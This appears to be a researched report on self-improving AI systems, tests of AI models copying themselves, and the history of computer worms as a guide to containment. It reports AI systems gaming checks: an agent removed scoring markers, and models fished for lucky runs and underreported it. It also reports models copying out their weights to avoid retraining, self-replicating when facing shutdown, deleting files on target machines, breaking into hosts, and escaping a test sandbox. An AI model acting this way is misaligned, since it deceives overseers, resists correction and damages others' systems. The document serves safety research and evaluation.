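1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
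2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

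The task counts are for SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A run had 80 rounds and took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task, using a second model to choose the best one.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
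|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of the gains carried over to other models and to a test that the agents had not evolved on, so the agents had learned more than tricks for one benchmark. Some of the apparent improvement was luck, though, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour a lucky agent. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

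Zhang and colleagues tested for recursion by having the first agent write all the changes. The new agents still improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This suggests the later agents were better at making improvements, but it doesn't show that improvement accelerated. The researchers leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

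Keeping weak agents also helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse.

People set the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model, benchmarks and rules for choosing parent agents, and the system could not change them. The model probably limited its progress the most. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes that the best score on SWE-bench rose from about 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a far larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine made by rewriting the software around a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also change the model by rewriting its own training code.

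The system also had a problem like EURISKO's. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on how rarely they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. The researchers found this because the archive records every change. All the agents ran in a sandbox with strict time limits, so the experiment provides little evidence about controlling such a system outside a sandbox.

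### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes closer to improving the model itself. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve saves the best versions and includes them in its requests for further changes. It can also revise the wording of those requests.

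AlphaEvolve, which ran on Gemini, helped speed up the training of future Gemini models. It made a piece of code that multiplies matrices during training 23 percent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

Making the code 23 percent faster cut training time by only 1 percent, an example of the bottlenecks that limit growth in theoretical models. The code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 percent. If each round of improvement saved another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback would take months to improve the next AlphaEvolve. The saving lets Google do slightly more training on the same chips, but it does not by itself make Gemini better at proposing changes.

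### Later self-improving systems

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that agents with high scores do not always have the best descendants. Their system therefore guides its search with a separate measure of an agent's ability to improve, based on all of the agent's descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It outperformed earlier self-improving systems on coding benchmarks while using less computing time. People still designed the measure that guides the search.

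The survey also covers Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task instead of first going through many generations.

Other systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Gödel Agent and the 2026 system Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure for modifying the agent, and that this brought gains in several fields, not only programming. That procedure was one of the main parts that people had fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a system that can rewrite its method of improvement still needs a way to tell whether the new method is better, usually a score that people have chosen.

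*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several recent experiments that apply the same idea directly to AI research. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and keeps those changes that improve a fixed measure. AIDE², from the company Weco, adds an outer loop that improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter and tests each change on separate benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and reported that the agents beat the contest's human baseline.

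Models have improved very quickly at tasks like these. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training code of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But people and their AI tools trained each new Claude model between those dates, so the results don't show one system improving itself.

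The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve can improve parts of the machinery they use to learn and solve problems, but thinks they do not come close to showing a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them to attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals, in which chemists have made many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another. The comparison fits the published experiments, in which people still supply the models, the scores and the computers. However, it doesn't show how hard the remaining steps are, and they may be much easier in software, where the parts already run together.

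### Inventing a training method

All of these systems need a score that a computer can calculate quickly. Much AI research has no such score, because researchers first have to decide which question to ask and what would count as an answer. Two tests from 2026 left more of these decisions to agents.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method as a starting point and 3,000 hours of processor time on specialized AI chips. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

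GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, or 35 percent by a more generous calculation. But the method made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied its useful parts from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. People therefore had to check every result, which reduces the time that automation saves. In a self-improving system without such checks, false gains could build up over many rounds.

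By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models were available that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Even these models did not match the original paper's results, so the method was hard to implement as well as to think of.

### Answering a question from an unpublished paper

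Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model handles well. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents could search the web, but the human researchers' answers were not online.

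The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem they met except one bug in the software around the model. Of the 11 collaborators of the researchers who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

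The human authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small and weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget left.

Feedback did not help much. The AI reviewers the agents consulted found many of the same faults that the human authors did, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

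Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since an agent trying to get a higher number has more reason to repeat an experiment until the result looks good.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But their objections were specific, and the AI reviewers shared many of them. The result is fairly strong evidence about these agents on these questions, and weaker evidence about AI research in general.

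Kirgis and colleagues' study is also not evidence that AI can't have original ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Klainerman describes a mass release of further results the next month. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, often by computer, so an agent can find out that an approach has failed and try another. The agents in the study had no such clear signal that their research design was bad.

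How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how much AI progress comes from new ideas. Clark thinks AI systems can't yet invent radically new ones, but may not need to. He believes that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already very good at this kind of engineering. He expects AI to be able to advance itself this way, though more slowly than if it also had new insights.

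One such insight in the NanoGPT speedrun was Muon, a training method from original human research. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it cut the contest's training time by 21 percent in one step. For comparison, the paper describes an AI system that made a piece of code for the biology program AlphaFold over 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the AI's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. Gains from refining existing methods could continue for a long time, but they may run out sooner if nobody, human or AI, finds new methods to refine.

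## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

The programs in Tierra and BFF were tiny, and the simulated machines they ran on gave each copy everything it needed. AI models are far larger. The weights of one model in the tests below take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly two billion times as much as a BFF program. Since late 2024, researchers have tested whether AI systems can move and restart a model that large without human help.

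### What a copy needs

A working copy of an AI model needs the model's weights, suitable chips, and a program that runs the model. It also needs a second program, often called a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes and passes it instructions, without which the copy would run but do nothing.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, divide the process into four stages:

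1. The system gets access to another machine.
2. It transfers its weights and code to that machine.
3. It installs any missing software and starts the model.
4. It starts the harness, so that the new copy can take on tasks.

The copy must also be able to run without the original. An agent based on a closed model can copy its harness, but both harnesses depend on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop both at once. Most tests of complete self-replication therefore use open-weight models.

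*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to copy itself from its inclination to do so, and measures only ability, as most of the tests do. If researchers tell a model to copy itself and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. Ability is enough for misuse, because a criminal can give the same instruction. An AI system that escaped its developers on its own initiative would need the inclination as well.

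### Copying when the model already has access

In the simplest test, the copy stays on the same computer. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two open-weight models, with ten attempts each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times, and neither refused. Each system started in the folder that held its own code and weights, so it mainly had to work out how to start a second copy.

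Some of the failures were basic. In three attempts, Llama did not determine what a copy required. For example, it sometimes missed that the copy needed its own running model. In another failed attempt, an agent identified its own model as a possible obstacle to the new one and shut it down, which ended the agent's run.

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers a wider range of skills but tests them separately. Its 20 families of tasks include obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a model on new machines, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

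High scores on separate skills don't guarantee success at the whole process. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, its chance of success on each attempt is only about 7 percent. Its chance of completing four such steps, each on the first attempt, would be about 1 in 50,000. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would do far better, but tests of separate skills don't measure how much better.

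The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves to keep a service running (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The researchers ran each agent as a service on a cluster of machines, where an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's instances to free resources. They told the agent to keep its service available, but not how. Adding instances to the old service helped only temporarily, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a new, separate service.

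Of the 21 models and variants, 18 started a new instance in some attempts, but only seven set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of its attempts, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. Qwen2.5-72B started new instances in 80 percent of attempts but always added them to the service that was losing them. Other agents made far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three instances in 80 percent of attempts, though it set up a separate service in only 20 percent.

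Making these copies was much easier than full self-replication would be. An agent could start a copy from a stored image of its program, on machines it already had permission to use. Several agents used closed models, whose weights never left the companies' servers. The test therefore shows more about how agents respond to a threat than about whether they can move themselves elsewhere.

The later test by Pan and colleagues required all four stages. They gave 32 open-weight models ten attempts each to copy themselves into a new virtual machine on the same physical server. They supplied the access key but deliberately left some necessary software off the requirements list, so the agent had to find out what was missing. An attempt succeeded only if the new model and the new harness were both running and answering requests.

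Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best model succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to succeed more often (the correlation was 0.69). In a separate trial where the target had too little disk space, Qwen2.5-72B deleted files there to make room for itself. A system that copies itself can therefore do damage even if nobody has asked it to.

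### Breaking in before copying

In all of these tests, the researchers provided the new machine. In a study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, the agent had to break into a machine.

The break-in was deliberately easy. Each target ran a web application with a single, simple weakness and had no firewall or intrusion detection. The agent received the target's address and an explicit instruction to break in and install a complete AI system there. An attempt succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

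The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on company servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model giving the commands | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
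| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

Counting refusals as failures would make some of these figures much lower. GPT-5.4's success rate would fall from 33 to 15 percent, because it refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability. Refusals also give little lasting protection in open-weight models, which anyone can modify.

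The small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's rate while running on a single data-centre chip. The comparison is rough because the open-weight models used different harnesses from the closed ones and handed the copying stage to a second agent.

Almost all of the Claude models' improvement was in installing the copy. Claude Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight, started the model in four and got answers from it in two. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs. Moving large files and setting up software are ordinary engineering tasks, so training models to be better engineers will probably also make them better at copying themselves.

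Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada, with a single set of instructions. It broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three copies were made in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the last was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

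Air and colleagues had chosen the targets and arranged for each copy to find the next target at the same address. On the open internet, a copy would have to search for machines it could reach and break into that also had suitable chips and enough disk space. They did not test this search, which they think is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

Experts disagree about how alarming the results are. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even medium monitoring.

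Air and colleagues point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day median is for intrusions in general, and sending more than 100 gigabytes to a new machine is easier to notice than most of them. But such transfers are routine at organisations that run their own AI models, which are also the ones with suitable chips.

### A worm with its own model

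In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm that had to choose its targets from a whole network. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing the weaknesses those attacks use. The prototype used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, to work out a separate approach to each machine.

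The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 hosts, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had given the hosts weaknesses common in company networks. Each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

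Most small devices can't run a language model. When the worm reached a host with a suitable graphics chip, it installed its own copy of the model there. On other hosts it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a model on one of the more powerful machines. Many of the 20.4 copies therefore depended on a model running elsewhere, and if defenders had removed every machine that ran the model, the remaining copies could not have planned new attacks. But defenders would have had to find all of those machines, because no central server controlled the worm. An AI company could not have cut the worm off either, because it did not use any company's service.

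The worm also broke into hosts through three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended, using information from the published security notices. Organisations often take weeks or months to install patches, so a worm like this could exploit new vulnerabilities before they are fixed.

David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). He said that such a worm is more dangerous than earlier ones because it can learn, but that defenders can use the same technology to find and repair weaknesses. "Learning" here means that the worm gathers information about a target and changes its plan when an approach fails. The worm copies the model unchanged to each new host with a suitable chip.

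Guan and colleagues left out features that would have hidden the worm or erased its traces, and they added others to contain it. A criminal's version might therefore spread more effectively. But the prototype depended heavily on its harness, which supplied technical knowledge that small models lack. Skilled people designed that software, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could become a worm by itself.

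### Small models on household devices

Powerful chips are fairly scarce, and their owners can watch them. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether self-replicating AI could do without such chips. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested small models on the kinds of hardware found in products such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model to run on eight of the nine types of hardware.

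Running on a device is only part of self-replication. Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, only the more capable open-weight model GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole process. So the models small enough to suit household devices had not shown that they could copy themselves.

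Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models may be possible shortly afterwards. This forecast also assumes that the simplified tests are a good guide to real devices.

Such a replicator might take days to double its numbers. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months. It would be hard to shut down because it would have no central off switch. Ordinary worms have already caused this problem in real networks.

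### Whether models copy themselves unasked

Researchers have seen models try to copy themselves without a direct instruction, but usually in situations that gave them a reason to. In one trial by Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B read a notice that its system would be permanently shut down and replaced. Its task was to analyse the notice and keep the system and its processes running during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. As Pan and colleagues note, it had no explicit instruction to do so, but copying was an obvious way to do the task, and a single trial doesn't show how often this would happen.

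The same applies to the Shanghai tests, in which the agents had orders to keep a service available. In earlier work at the laboratory, agents had to keep a service responsive as demand changed, and over half of the models tried to copy themselves. Liu and colleagues note that some highly capable models in that work stayed within their limits, while similarly capable ones copied themselves excessively. A model's inclination to copy itself therefore doesn't depend only on its ability, and developers can probably influence it.

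Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2024 that a model may be inclined to copy itself. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights out, the model tried to do so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. It was trying to avoid being changed rather than carrying out a user's task, but the researchers had designed the situation to bring out this behaviour.

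The UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' success on its tests of the skills needed to self-replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. They think this could change as companies train models to pursue longer tasks, since an agent that stays running is more likely to finish, but this argument is mainly theoretical so far.

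### What the tests leave out

None of these tests involved defenders looking for the copies and removing them, so the results show only how fast copies appear. Self-replication gets out of control only if copies appear faster than people can delete them.

The tests also avoid the problem of paying for compute. In most, the researchers supplied the machines, and in the others the agent took over machines they had prepared. A system that didn't break into computers would have to rent them and get past any identity checks. Air and colleagues put the price of renting the chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at one to two dollars an hour, so each copy would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. RepliBench tests some of the skills involved, but nobody has shown an AI system supporting a growing number of copies this way.

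Evidence about persistence is also limited. The worm's runs lasted a week, and Palisade stopped its chain after three copies. A real replicator would have to survive restarts, software updates and hardware replacements, perhaps for months.

Finally, the tests show self-replication but not recursive self-improvement, because the copies did not improve. In Palisade's tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The targets changed at each stage, so the decline doesn't prove that the copies got worse, but nothing suggests that they got better. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the first machine. A system that did this could in principle switch to a newer model, but people would have made that improvement.

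### How strong the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They judged how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and whether the results would carry over to the real world. They call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

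The review gives autonomous replication the lower rating of "speculative". It includes only two studies of the ability, and counts Pan and colleagues' test of 32 models as weak evidence for it and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. But the two results are compatible, because a model can be good at copying itself to a machine it has access to but bad at obtaining machines, which RepliBench also tests.

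The review appeared in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it leaves out the Palisade study, the worm prototype, the 2026 Shanghai tests and Anthropic's work on household devices. Uuk and colleagues objected that neither of the two studies they considered showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and obtaining more compute. The Palisade chain and the worm now cover part of that series, because the agents acquired new machines themselves and their copies continued the process. Avoiding detection remains untested. Under the review's rules, the property would move up to "weakly plausible" if most of the usable evidence pointed that way, and the newer studies would probably be enough.

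A much higher rating may be impossible to reach safely. The most realistic test would be to release a self-replicating AI onto the internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues recognise this limit and warn against treating weak evidence as a sign of low risk.

AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, an early version of Anthropic's policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer includes it in the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

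## What computer worms and AI incidents show about containment

Nobody tried to remove the copies in the laboratory tests of self-replicating AI, so the tests don't show how well copies would survive such attempts. Computer worms provide some evidence of this, because they have spread through real networks whose owners were trying to stop them.

Programmers have lost control even of a worm they wrote to do useful work. Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto built worms that ran programs on idle office computers. They left a small one running overnight and found the next morning that it had crashed machines all over the building, perhaps because one copy had become corrupted. They had included an emergency signal to stop every copy in case of such an accident.

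### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet on 2 November 1988. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs, guessing passwords, and using connections between machines that accepted each other's users without a password. It had no stop signal. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that a copy was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. Eastern time and that the worm had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT by midnight.

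Press reports said the worm infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains why this figure is unreliable. MIT had estimated that the worm infected 10 percent of MIT's own machines, and somebody applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users elsewhere thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000. That would be 2 to 5 percent of the network, which fits Spafford's figure of less than 5 percent.

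The worm could run on only two types of computer. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 break-in attempts over 12 hours, and all of them failed. When two copies were running on the same machine, one was supposed to quit, but one copy in seven never checked for others. Copies piled up until some machines crashed, which prompted administrators to look for the cause.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the worm overnight, and Berkeley published the first remedies by 5 a.m. Patches for the software flaws followed that evening, and by the end of the next day the worm was gone from most sites. Many sites had disconnected themselves, which may have slowed the cleanup because the fixes travelled over the same network as the worm. One warning, sent at 3:34 a.m. with instructions for stopping the worm, took more than 24 hours to get through. A few copies survived for about a month,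 and the last recorded attempt to infect a machine came in early December.

### SQL Slammer, 2003

Slammer spread too fast for anyone to respond. It attacked Microsoft's database software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. The worm was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. An infected machine sent this packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

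Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The team's shorter report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, gives an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies, by then sending 55 million packets a second, had used up much of the bandwidth they needed. The congestion cut off whole sites, and airlines cancelled flights.

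Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the packets. Cohen had proved that no program can detect every virus, but these operators had to recognise only one worm, and it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Blocking relieved the congestion but came too late to affect the number of infections. Moore and colleagues point out that the worm was easy to find because it kept sending packets. If it had stopped after ten minutes, defenders might never have identified many of the infected machines.

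Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, but the worm could reinfect an unpatched machine, and some owners never installed the patch. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, reports that 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day were still sending Slammer-type traffic in 2003 and 2004, compared with about 50 a day in November 2016. Shortt (2011), in *Port 1434*, noticed a sharp drop in this traffic around 9 and 10 March 2011 but could not establish the cause.

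### Conficker, 2008

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used. It spread much more slowly than Slammer but could infect far more machines. The security company F-Secure estimated that it had infected nearly nine million by mid-January 2009.

In December, Conficker's creators released a version that could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing passwords on local networks. The copies checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions, at first 250 a day. Companies, researchers and internet registries formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those addresses before the creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

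The Conficker Working Group kept the worm's creators from using most of the infected machines, but it could not remove the worm from them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, long after the creators had abandoned the worm, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

### Shai-Hulud, 2025

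In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Programmers build software from npm's packages and usually install them automatically. The worm used this system as follows:

1. A developer installs an infected package, which runs the worm.
2. The worm searches the developer's computer for passwords and access tokens and posts them on a public page.
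3. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the developer's own packages and publishes them as new versions.
4. Other developers install those versions.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages within about a week. It could spread further only from the computers of people who published packages, a small minority of those who install them. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected versions and blocked uploads that showed signs of the worm.

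Slammer's defenders had no such central point of control. Even with one, removing the packages did not cancel the stolen passwords or clean the computers that had already installed them. A modified version of the worm appeared in November and affected hundreds more packages. The security company Wiz found data stolen in this outbreak in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. The new version could delete a user's files if it failed to steal anything or spread. As with Conficker, people made the changes to the worm, which only copied them.

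### When an outbreak levels off and when it ends

A simple model from the study of epidemics describes how such outbreaks grow:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

Here I is the number of infected hosts and N is the total number of suitable hosts. The spread rate, b, is the number of new hosts that each infected host would infect per day if all the others were uninfected. The removal rate, d, is the proportion of infected hosts that defenders clean per day. The expression in brackets is the share of suitable hosts that are uninfected. As this share falls, more of the worm's attempts hit hosts that are already infected.

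The outbreak levels off when new infections equal removals, which happens when b(1 − I/N) = d. The infected share is then 1 − d/b. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, 80 percent of hosts stay infected. If d is 0.6 instead, defenders remove copies faster than the worm can replace them, and the outbreak ends.

| Removal rate per day (b = 0.5) | Early course of the outbreak | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
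| 0 | Doubles every 1.4 days | 100% |
| 0.1 | Doubles every 1.7 days | 80% |
| 0.4 | Doubles every 6.9 days | 20% |
| 0.6 | Halves about every 6.9 days | None |

Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, which corresponds to b of about 7,000 per day. To stop it by cleaning machines, defenders would have had to clean each one within about 12 seconds of infection, on average. Moore and colleagues concluded that defence against such worms has to be automatic.

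In the model, a worm can infect a cleaned machine again. A patch prevents this and so reduces N, which is how administrators got rid of the Morris worm. Defenders in the model are also equally likely to clean any infected machine, but in reality some owners act within hours and others never do. Slammer and Conficker lasted for years after most people had dealt with them because the removal rate was close to zero on neglected machines, even though the average rate was high enough to end the outbreaks.

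Copying alone therefore levels off, because each new copy leaves fewer hosts for the next, whereas self-improvement speeds up if r is above 1. A better version of a worm can raise b, avoid removal or run on more kinds of machine, as Conficker's later versions did. But there still cannot be more copies than suitable hosts.

### When the replicator is an AI model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. The agents did not copy themselves, but Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain.

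An AI model that did replicate would spread more slowly than Slammer because it is much larger. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, an infected machine could send out more than 30,000 copies of Slammer every second. Sending the 119 gigabytes of weights used in one of the laboratory tests would take more than two and a half hours. Large models also need powerful chips, which makes N smaller.

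Smaller models could remove much of this protection. Suppose a replicator on household devices, of the kind Zhou and Freeman considered, doubled every three days when nobody removed it. Its b would be about 0.23. If owners cleaned half of the infected devices every ten days, roughly as long as companies take to detect an intrusion, d would be about 0.07, and 70 percent of suitable devices would stay infected. To end the outbreak, owners would have to clean half of the infected devices in less than three days, and few people check household devices that often.

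An AI replicator might also adapt to its targets, as the prototype worm built by Guan and colleagues did. In a Live Science analysis, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) notes that not all experts see a reason to panic. Patches would still help, because each one leaves a replicator fewer ways in.

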